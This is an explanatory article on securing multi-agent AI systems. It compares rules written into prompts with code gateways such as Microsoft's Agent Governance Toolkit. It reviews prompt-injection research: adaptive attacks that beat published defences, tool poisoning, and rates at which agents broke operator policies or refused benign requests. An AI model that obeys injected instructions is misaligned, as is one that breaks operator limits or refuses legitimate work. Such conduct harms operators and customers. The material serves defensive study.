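# Gateways in Code and Guardrails in Prompts for Securing Multi-Agent AI Systems

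## Agents, tool calls and the two places to put a rule

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools and act on the results. By itself, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot issue a refund. Developers make it an agent by attaching a program that treats some of its output as requests, such as to send an email or query a database. The program carries out each request and feeds the result back to the model as text, and this repeats until the task is done. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass messages, tasks or results to one another and often have different permissions.

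Once an agent can spend money or delete files, its operator will want rules about what it may do. The operator can write a rule into the prompt, the text the model reads, and rely on the model to follow it. Or a program between the model and its tools can refuse any call that breaks the rule. Many security engineers consider only the program a security boundary. They argue this partly from how language models work and partly from ideas about operating systems that date from the early 1970s.

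### One tool call, from text to payment

A tool call is a structured request from an agent to run a named function with given arguments. Suppose a customer wants $180 back and the model's output is that the company should pay. What comes out of the model is a short piece of text, roughly like this:

```json
{ "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 180 } }
```

No money has moved at this point. The application that runs the model, usually called the client, parses the text and sends it to the server that hosts the tool. The server runs the function, sends the payment and returns a result ("refund issued"). The client adds that result to the text the model reads on the next pass through the loop. Everything after the model's output is ordinary software, and a programmer can insert a check at any of those steps.

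The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which agents discover and call tools hosted on servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. A client first asks a server for its tools and receives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its arguments, which the client passes to the model. When the model's output names a tool, the client sends the server a second type of message containing the tool's name and arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on these messages, describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model's output determines which tool runs and when. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the standard also covers how client and server agree on a version and,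 for connections over HTTP, how a client proves its identity and access rights.

The protocol does not determine whether a particular call should run. When Microsoft introduced its own gateway in April 2026, it objected that MCP has no built-in checkpoint to decide whether this agent may invoke this tool, with these arguments, at this time. The objection is correct but slightly unfair, because the specification does require some controls. Servers must validate inputs, limit the rate of calls and "implement proper access controls", and they may limit the tools they list to those a caller's credentials permit. But each server's developer decides what "proper" means, and permission to use a refund tool does not establish permission to refund $180 on a particular order. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

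The July 2026 revision did not close the gap. Before the release, SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* described it as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. The revision did, however, make an outside check easier to build. In the example published with the release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the tool's name is in the request header, and server developers can choose arguments to be copied there too. A program along the route can then act on them without unpacking the message.

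### A refund rule written twice

A small refund service might have three agents. The first reads and summarises customer mail, the second decides the case, and the third issues payments. Only the third has access to the payment tool. The company has a firm rule that refunds above $100 need approval.

In the prompt of the payment agent, the rule is a sentence:

> You issue refunds to customers. Never issue a refund above $100 without approval.

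In code, it is an if-statement before the payment call:

```python
if amount > 100 and not approvals.contains(order_id, amount):
    refuse("Refunds above $100 need approval")
else:
    payments.send(order_id, amount)
```

The sentence is a prompt-based guardrail, a rule in the text the model reads that the model itself has to follow. The if-statement belongs in a gateway, a program outside the model that every tool call must pass through and that allows, refuses or holds the call. A gateway's policy is the set of rules it applies, written in a form a program can evaluate. Here the policy is a single condition. That condition is a deterministic check, which means it always gives the same verdict for the same input and recorded state.

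The recorded state in this case is the list of approvals, and the security of the check depends largely on who can write to it. If the payment agent could supply the approval itself, for example as an argument in the call, the check would still rely on trusting the model.

The sentence in the prompt can cover cases that the if-statement misses. A capable model may well treat two $90 refunds on one order as an attempt to get around the limit, while the if-statement as written allows both. But the if-statement returns the same result however moving an email is, because the email isn't part of its input.

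### Why an email can work as an instruction

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's email and the result of the last tool call as one sequence of text. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the operator's part more weight, which helps. But the model's response to those markers is learned, and nothing in the model's design prevents a sentence in the email from having the effect of an instruction. Language models have no separation as firm as that of a database, where a programmer can pass the command and the customer's input separately and the database will then never execute the input as a command.

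Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who types into the refund chat that the $100 limit no longer applies. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the text in a web page, document or email that an agent will later open. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) traces the direct form to Perez and Ribeiro's attacks on GPT-3 and the indirect form to later work by Greshake and colleagues. Indirect injection is more troublesome for agents because reading other people's text is a large part of what operators want them for.

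The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack episodes, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two measures can differ greatly. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker with 25 tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defence it faces. A defence that stops nearly every attack on a fixed list can do far worse against an adaptive one, as Aljumaily and colleagues recount of a dozen published defences.

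### What changes with several agents

In the refund service, the attacker's text enters through the agent with the least power. A customer writes that a manager has already agreed to $900. The mail agent summarises this as "refund of $900 requested, manager has approved." The deciding agent receives the summary from another agent in the system, not directly from the customer. The payment agent then gets an instruction to pay, with nothing in it to show that the approval was a claim in a customer's email. This happens even though none of the three agents is malicious and each does roughly its job.

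*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes a recurring pattern in which attacker-controlled content passes through honest specialist agents to a privileged tool. The survey separates the transfer of a message from the use of authority. A transfer should preserve the sender's identity, the origin of the content and the purpose of the task. When an agent acts, it should stay within the authority and purpose that someone originally allowed. Even an accurate summary can leave out a fact that a later check would need. One remedy is a provenance label, which records where data came from or how secret it is. Software keeps the label attached as agents use the data.

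Adding agents doesn't necessarily make a system less secure. Yang and colleagues point out that the same architecture may raise or lower the risk depending on models, roles and protocols, and they ask what happens to an attack when the agents no longer interact. The same $900 email might also work on a single agent that both read mail and issued payments. Splitting the work at least keeps the payment tool away from the agent that reads strangers' mail, but whether that helps depends on what the payment agent accepts from the other two.

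### Older principles

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem when many users first shared one machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how to defend a system against a malicious user with legitimate access. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

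The last condition is the hardest to meet. Anderson argued that GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed it because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test with any assurance of completeness. A language model with billions of parameters fails by a much wider margin. A gateway with a short policy has a chance of passing, provided that no tool call can bypass it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, turned such experience into design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Another, least privilege, requires every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly so that an accident or error does less damage. Least privilege is why the mail agent in the refund service has no payment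 tool. It is also a reason for egress control, which limits where a program may send data over the network. Complete mediation requires every request to the payment system to go through the if-statement.

The tutorial also has a passage that fits prompt rules fairly well. Some systems of the time had no real protection but many features to prevent mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder granted that these features might be good enough that any remaining breach was probably deliberate, but they still thought it wrong to claim that such systems provided any security. They also warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may produce false confidence in the system as a whole, and this warning applies to gateways in code.

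A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that someone induces to use it on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, and the billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote it, and the billing information was lost. Hardy located the fault in a program that "runs with authority stemming from two sources", its own and its user's, with no way to keep them apart. The payment agent that pays out because of a customer's email is also a confused deputy.

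Checking file names more carefully did little to solve the problem. Hardy reports that the conditions for opening a file grew to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and that each new permission created security holes in programs that had been secure before. He preferred capabilities, references that name a resource and carry the right to use it, so that the compiler could write its debugging output only where its user was allowed to.

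### What a model tends to do and what it can do

Prompts and training shape what a model tends to do, while code limits what it can do. Those who favor relying on code argue that even a strong tendency has exceptions, and attackers look for them. In an internal Microsoft test, about a quarter of adversarial scenarios got past prompt rules, and the company concluded that instruction-following alone should not count as a security boundary.

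The case for working on the model is that fixed rules cover only what their writers foresaw. An if-statement can't be used to judge whether a complaint is genuine or whether a permitted email is misleading. A strict policy will also block legitimate actions that its writer didn't anticipate. These judgements require a language model, either the agent's own or a model judge, which is a second model that reads a proposed action and approves or blocks it. Most practitioners use both kinds of defence, and the dispute is over which one an operator can rely on when the other fails.

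Aljumaily and colleagues compared the two on small open-weights models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, running 156 attack episodes for each combination of model and defence. Behind a gateway that allowed only what the user's task called for, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes respectively, but the gateway let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. On the larger model, marking untrusted text and adding a model that scanned for injections did better than the gateway, reducing the share of successful attacks to 0%. The attacks were static, so the results don't show how either defence would fare against an adaptive attacker.

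The simulations included a model that always obeys the attacker. Defences inside the prompt failed in every episode with this model, which the assumption more or less guarantees. The simulated gateway still let something unauthorised through in 23.1% of episodes. None of it was rated severe, and it was mostly permitted actions with bad content, such as a false report or an email with a phishing link. Adding the model-based defences to the gateway cut the success rate of a single ordinary injection from about 4% to 0.3%, but about 4.5% fewer legitimate tasks were finished. With the fully compromised model, unauthorised actions still got through in 23.1% of episodes.

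## How well models keep rules written in their prompts

Much of the evidence against prompt rules comes from researchers who used adaptive attacks on defences that had done well against fixed ones.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences. Three used only the prompt. These included spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Three more retrained the model on examples of attacks, and four were detectors, separate classifiers that scan text for injections. The last two relied on a check that the attacker supposedly knew nothing about. One of them, MELON, runs the agent again with a different task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear, since calls that don't depend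 on the user's request probably came from injected text. Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content from the model, and most of the others target prompt injection.

In every attack, the attacker proposed a text, scored how close it came to working, kept the best candidates, revised them and repeated the process. In some experiments a language model did the revising, and in others the researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five rounds on each test case. When attacking detectors, the attacker could also see their confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether they could break a defence at all, and they left the question of how much computing power an attack needs for later work.

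Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded in as few as 1% of test cases against spotlighting and sandwiching, while the adaptive search succeeded in more than 95% against both. Against one of the retrained models, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search succeeded in more than 90% of cases against three of the four detectors and in 71% against the fourth. It defeated MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing of the hidden second run and in 95% when the attacker knew the design. Most of the twelve defenses had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. A case counts as a success if the search ends with a working attack, however many candidates failed first.

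People did even better than the automated search. In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 participants together beat all 40 challenges. On a subset that both attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, as a group, succeeded every time.

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the results can't be used to rank them, and newer models have since replaced the ones the defences used. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that detectors take few resources to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. They were more critical of prompt-based defences, finding no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with and without them.

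### An ordinary business rule in the prompt

Operators also worry about whether an agent will follow a business rule when a user simply asks for something the rule forbids. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon's AWS AI Labs with their PolicyGym dataset.

PolicyGym builds its test cases in simulated applications, each with its own tools and a resettable database. The researchers wrote rule templates in ten families, including caps on amounts, limits on backdating, access only to one's own records, and approval above a threshold. Filling in a template produces a rule, such as "no transfer may exceed $500," and a small program that checks it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a user's request that would break the rule if the agent carried it out, or a matching request that would not. Claude Sonnet 5 read the request without seeing the policy and proposed a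 tool call, which the framework executed and recorded. A case entered the test set only if the checking program could reach a definite verdict and a human reviewer approved the label a language model had given the case.

This left 1,374 episodes, half threats and half benign. In 1,070 of them, the application belongs to a group that also supplied training data for a guard ("in-domain"), and in the other 304 it does not ("out-of-domain"). Every violating call uses a permitted tool, so a list of allowed tools would catch none of them. The violation is in the amount, the record or the database's state, as with the $100 refund limit.

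The attack success rate here is the share of threat episodes in which at least one violating call runs. The guards in the table are model judges that read the policy and the proposed call.

| System | Violations, in-domain | Violations, out-of-domain | Benign requests refused, in-domain | Benign requests refused, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, no policy | 98.5% | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
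| Sonnet 5, policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.6% | 13.8% | 15.1% | 19.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 14.5% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Clef-Flash as guard | 13.5% | 10.5% | 12.1% | 13.2% |
| Phi-4 as guard | 15.0% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 31.6% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, an earlier specialised guard | 32.5% | 28.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
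| Qwen3-14B as guard, after training | 8.2% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

The 98.5% in the first row results almost entirely from how the researchers chose the threat episodes. They collected them from Sonnet 5 itself, working without the policy, and kept the ones in which it broke a rule. The fall to 14.8% therefore shows that the prompt has a large effect, but not that an agent without a policy would break rules 98.5% of the time in ordinary use.

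The more important result is in the second row, where a current model with the policy in its prompt still broke the policy in about one threat episode in seven and refused about one legitimate request in eleven. The violation rate is lower than the 26.67% in Microsoft's internal test of prompt rules, though the two tests have little in common. It may also be too low, because nobody revised the requests after seeing how Sonnet 5 responded to the policy.

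Moving the policy to a second model's prompt didn't help by itself. These guard models missed roughly as many violations as Sonnet 5 did, and some blocked far more legitimate work. Shang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B as a guard for ten rounds. In each round, an attacking model wrote new requests, and the guard learned from a balanced set of compliant and violating calls, including calls it had misjudged. The training cut violations by 40–44% compared with Sonnet 5 enforcing the policy itself.

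Part of the gain from training comes from where the guard sets its threshold for blocking a call. The guard can answer "verify" as well as "block", and the main results count only "block" as stopping a call. If "verify" also counts as a refusal, the trained guard's violations fall to about 3%, but it refuses 12.5% of benign requests in-domain and 17.8% out-of-domain. Under the same rule, the untrained guard lets through only 3.2% of violations in-domain and 4.6% out-of-domain, and it refuses slightly more benign requests than the trained guard.

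Shang and colleagues did not compare any guard with complete checks in code, and they say that an operator who has such checks can use them directly. They argue for a trained guard because companies often have policies in ordinary language with no matching code. But a program could judge every case in the test set. For rules of this type, an operator who doesn't write the program accepts an 8% failure rate. The program has to test the right thing, though. PolicyGym's approval rule only checks whether the call contains an approval field, which an agent could fill in itself.

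### One attempt and a hundred

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The results are from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. The benchmark grew out of a contest with 1.8 million submissions, according to Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, and most of it is private. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers and for outsiders to check the results.

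If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Anthropic's figure is lower, but this doesn't show that persistence is ineffective against Opus 4.7, because rounding alone could explain the difference. A true rate of 0.06% also rounds to 0.1%, and it gives 5.8% after 100 independent attempts.

Differences between scenarios could also explain it. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time on average. Yet making 100 attempts at each scenario would produce a success in only 6.3% of scenarios on average, because most of the attempts go to scenarios where no attack works. An attacker who learns from each failure would raise that figure. Two rounded numbers aren't enough to tell these effects apart.

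For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The simple formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. In fact, more than a third of the targets withstood 100 attempts, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. The formula is too pessimistic here because some targets were much harder than others, so an attack that had failed many times was less likely to work on the next try.

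The rate after 100 attempts fell from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 5–6% for Opus 4.7, if both models were tested on the same benchmark, as seems likely.

### Newer models

Claude models did so well on that benchmark that it stopped being informative. TechFeed reports that it has been replaced by a new benchmark developed by Anthropic with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Results on the two benchmarks aren't comparable. The last column below shows the results we would expect if attempts were independent.

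| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives further attack success rates for 15 attempts. The rate is 5.9% for Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 30.4% and 43.9% for Terra and Luna, the two other versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 identifies prompt injection as the area of largest gain in the company's tests of agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 scenarios. This is a good result, though if the scenarios were a random sample, it would still be compatible with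 a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

OpenAI's own tests rank the models differently. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Luna is therefore the most robust of the three in OpenAI's test on indirect attacks and the least robust in Gray Swan's test, so an operator who relied on only one of them could easily choose the wrong model.

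The setting matters at least as much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5, about a tenth of its single-attempt rate on the earlier benchmark, and in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhao and colleagues connected five models from early 2026 to real test accounts for email, chat and code, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Across 169 attack cases, the success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% depending on the model.

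Developers also differ in how much they report. When VentureBeat compared their safety documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. This makes Anthropic look worse than if it had published a single score, as OpenAI did.

### Instruction hierarchy and spotlighting

Part of the improvement probably comes from instruction hierarchy training. Developers rank the sources of text a model reads, usually with the operator's prompt at the top, the user below it, and web pages, documents and tool results at the bottom. They then train the model on examples where the sources conflict, rewarding it for following the higher-ranked one. After enough of this training, a blunt command in a web page seldom works. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports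 that the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025.

Training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the ranking of sources, because the model learns the ranking from examples and an attacker can look for text unlike any of them. In both Nasr's and Kurakin's experiments, a common type of successful attack made the attacker's action look like a step required by the user's own task. A model that accepts this finds no conflict between sources, so it doesn't apply the ranking.

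A hierarchy also depends on the application labelling each source correctly. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, every group-chat attack succeeded on all five models. They point out that an agent's software may pass a stranger's chat message to the model in a role meant for instructions, in which case even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will follow the stranger's instructions. A similar problem arises when the attacker's text arrives through the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into a coding agent, and the attack worked in 24 of 25 runs.

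In PolicyGym, by contrast, the operator's policy openly conflicts with the user's request, and the model should follow the policy. Sonnet 5 broke the policy in 13–15% of threat episodes. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 5.9% of the time. The tests are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that ignoring a stranger's instructions and enforcing a numerical limit when a customer is polite are separate skills.

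Spotlighting supplies the labels without retraining. A program marks text from outside, and the prompt tells the model to treat marked text as material to read and never as instructions. This takes little effort and helps against known attacks. The program can identify where a piece of text came from quite reliably, but the model's response to the mark is again learned, and Nasr and colleagues got past spotlighting in more than 95% of cases. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft treats spotlighting as one layer among several, alongside a detector and FIDES, a system that tracks the flow of information and blocks injections deterministically.

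### When a low rate is low enough

An operator might reasonably answer that no security control is perfect and that models are improving quickly. Schneier on Security calls preventing prompt injection "impossible in the general case" but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. If an agent sorts support tickets or drafts emails for a person to send, a wrong action wastes a few minutes. At a failure rate of 0.2%, building and maintaining a gateway could cost more than the mistakes.

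The argument is sound for accidents and for attackers who try once, but it gets weaker when attackers can easily try many times. Suppose the refund service loses $900 each time an injected email works, and each email works 0.2% of the time. One email costs the company $1.80 on average, so 10,000 emails cost it $18,000 on average. This average is the same whether or not the attempts are correlated. If they are, however, most campaigns may fail completely while a few succeed hundreds of times, which is a realistic worry when many companies run the same model. Participants in the 464-person contest found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of its 41 target behaviours and several model families.

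The 0.2% also depends on the attacker's emails being no better than the attacks in the benchmark. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested stronger attacks, written by a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents share notes and a ranking of the best attacks so far, and together they get up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker's goal is a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request.

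Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted attacks in 87% of scenarios through the first 150 attempts and in 66% through the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% of scenarios at the full budget, and the three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 1% each. Recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public contest.

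A stronger attacker made a large difference. Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts when any of three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, but in only 87% of scenarios when Argon was also the attacker. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, the defender held in 35% of scenarios if the attackers had no stored strategies, and in 5% if they could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios. This is the opposite of the pattern with Opus 4.5, where repeated attempts achieved less than they would have if each attempt were independent.

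A real attacker might do worse, partly because the researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. The attackers' goals were also harmless, so a model had no dangerous-looking action to refuse. And the attackers received a score after every attempt, which a person sending emails to a company does not. In a smaller test, an open-weight model attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences switched on. It succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios from an older benchmark within 25 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues tested no Claude or GPT models, so it is unclear how well Opus 5 would resist these attacks.

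Operators can make retries harder by limiting the rate of requests and investigating failed attacks. These measures have limited effect because an attacker may be able to buy access to the same model, practise there unobserved, and send the company only the version that worked. The operator then sees one email, and a benchmark's single-attempt rate is a poor guide to whether that email will succeed.

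An operator has little reason to accept even a low violation rate for the $100 refund limit, since the if-statement that enforces it takes almost no work to write. A low rate is more valuable for rules that nobody can write as a condition, such as an instruction not to mislead customers, which would otherwise often go unenforced.

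## A gateway that checks each tool call: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

A company with dozens of tools and several teams building agents will soon have hundreds of if-statements checking tool calls, and it will want one place to keep the rules and a record of every decision. Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit for this purpose in April 2026 as free, open-source software. In Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique, compares agents to untrusted programs sharing a computer, and he borrows several of the toolkit's ideas from operating systems.

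The toolkit was in public preview in April, when Microsoft warned that features could change before general release. In June, Microsoft (2026) added the Agent Control Specification, a standard way for developers to state when and where an agent's policies apply.

### From the list of tools to the log

In its first check, before the agent calls any tool, the toolkit scans each tool's description for hidden instructions and looks for tool names that imitate others. This check defends against tool poisoning, in which whoever runs a tool server hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. For example, a currency converter's description might tell the payment agent to include customers' addresses in every request. The toolkit can block such a description before the model reads it.

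When the model proposes a call, the policy engine allows it, denies it or requires a person's approval. Operators can write the rules in YAML, a simple configuration format, or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar. According to Microsoft, the engine also classifies actions by intent, such as stealing or destroying data, however the agent phrases them. The toolkit then checks the tool's response against content rules before passing it to the model.

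The written rules depend on facts such as the tool's name and the amount. The other checks have to recognise an attack from its wording or apparent purpose, so they are more like the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated with adaptive attacks. Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of how well these checks work. It claimed in its April post that response inspection catches adversarial instructions, but according to its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning.

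Each agent has a cryptographic identity and signs its messages, so the payment agent can verify that a message came from the deciding agent. The signature doesn't show that the message is true. If the mail agent mistakes a customer's claim for a manager's approval, its message reporting that approval will still have a valid signature.

Each agent also has a trust score from 0 to 1,000, divided into five tiers. Violations lower the score and good behaviour can restore it. The score helps against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but less against a single malicious email, because the agent may have a perfect record until it reads the email. Four privilege rings, modelled on the privilege levels of a processor, limit what each agent can do, and an operator can shut an agent down immediately with a kill switch.

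Finally, the toolkit records the attempted call and the decision in a log. Each entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) that links it to the previous entry. Anyone who changes an old entry therefore has to recompute every later one to hide the change.

### The refund rule as a policy

Cedar returns either allow or deny, but the refund rule has a third outcome, which is to wait for approval. It is easier to write in Rego, where a rule can return any value:

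```rego
package refunds

default decision := "refuse"

valid_refund if {
    input.agent == "payment-agent"
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount > 0
}

approved if data.approvals[input.order_id] == input.amount

decision := "allow" if {
    valid_refund
    input.amount <= 100
}

decision := "allow" if {
    valid_refund
    approved
}

decision := "hold" if {
    valid_refund
    input.amount > 100
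    not approved
}
```

Here `input` is the request and `data` is information that the operator supplies. The gateway has to fill in `input.agent` from the caller's verified identity, while the amount comes from the model's output. Three calls get three different results:

| Agent | Refund | Approval on record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | $80 | None | Allow |
| Payment agent | $180 | None | Hold |
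| Mail agent | $80 | None | Refuse |

The mail agent's call fails because no rule covers it and the default is to refuse. The policy would also hold the $900 refund from the customer's email, because it checks only the operator's records for approvals. The program that runs the policy must then send the held call to a manager and record the answer. It should also delete each approval after use, or the agent could issue the same $900 refund twice.

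The distinction between facts the model supplies and facts it can't change also matters in Cedar, which Amazon's cloud division (AWS) developed. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* has an example in which only "Platinum" customers who order at least 50 items get a discount. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the quantity in its call, so the policy has to check it.

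Translating even a two-line requirement into a policy can introduce an error. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a refund tool's limit as "$500 or less", but the policy requires an amount below $500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500.

### What a 0% violation rate shows

Microsoft's benchmark has 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, based on a list of ten risks for AI agents from the software security nonprofit OWASP. The violation rate was 26.67% with rules only in the prompt. *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, an article by the vendor PolicyLayer, reports a rate of 0% with the toolkit and attributes both figures to Microsoft's .NET team. A third-party guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, also gives 0%, but Microsoft's April post gives only the figure for prompt rules.

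The number of violations is uncertain because 12 of 45 and 16 of 60 both give 26.67%. Microsoft describes the figure as more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeding, so 12 of 45 is more likely. If there were 16 violations, all from adversarial prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 36%. Both samples are small. For 12 of 45, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 41%, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks an operator would face.

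The main question about the 0% rate is who chose the rules and the scenarios. A deterministic check that stops an attack once will stop the identical attack every time, so repeating the test would reveal nothing new. Microsoft ran the evaluation internally and also matched the toolkit's features to the OWASP list behind the scenarios. Microsoft doesn't say in its April post whether the people who wrote the rules had already seen the prompts. If they had, the 0% rate shows that the engine works and that somebody wrote a suitable rule for each of 45 known attacks. That is a useful test of the software, but it gives little indication of how the rules would handle a new attack.

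A gateway that refused every call would also have a violation rate of 0%. The 15 valid prompts are there to rule this out, but Microsoft doesn't report in the post how many of them led to a completed action. It also doesn't name the model.

The scenarios probably included few harmful actions that the policy allowed. Such actions caused most of the gateway's failures in the simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit can't detect hallucinated content that an agent passes to a permitted tool.

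A new user of the toolkit shouldn't expect 0% either. Microsoft says operators must review and customise its sample rules before using them in production, and shouldn't assume any built-in set is exhaustive. The benchmark better supports the narrower claim that a program will apply a written rule more consistently than a model that reads the same rule in its prompt.

### How much time the checks take

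Within a single process, the checks take almost no time. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), evaluating ten policy rules took a median of 0.006 milliseconds, and evaluating 100 took 0.019. The full set of checks on an action, including the trust score, the privilege ring and the log, took a median of 0.069 milliseconds, about two thirds of it spent writing the log. One action in a hundred took longer than 0.416 milliseconds. The test involved no network or disk access. Microsoft estimates that one call to a language model takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds.

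Checking messages between agents takes longer. When the agents run on different machines, Microsoft expects the checks to add 5 to 50 milliseconds per exchange, mainly from signature verification and network traffic. The first contact between two agents is the slowest. A refund passes between agents twice, so the checks would add 10 to 100 milliseconds. The refund also needs at least three model calls, which together take 0.6 to 6 seconds, so customers are unlikely to notice the added delay.

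They are more likely to notice a refund that waits for a manager. AWS also warns of approval fatigue, which sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them carefully. A lower refund limit would send more cases to a manager, who might then check each one less carefully.

### Limits that Microsoft acknowledges

The toolkit's most serious limit is that it allows every action when no policy is loaded. If a developer installs it but forgets the policy files, the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The toolkit does refuse calls when an error occurs during evaluation. It also has a strict mode, which Microsoft recommends for production, that refuses anything no rule explicitly allows. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing by default in 1975. They reasoned that a mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, which users quickly report, while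 a mistake in a system that allows by default may go unnoticed.

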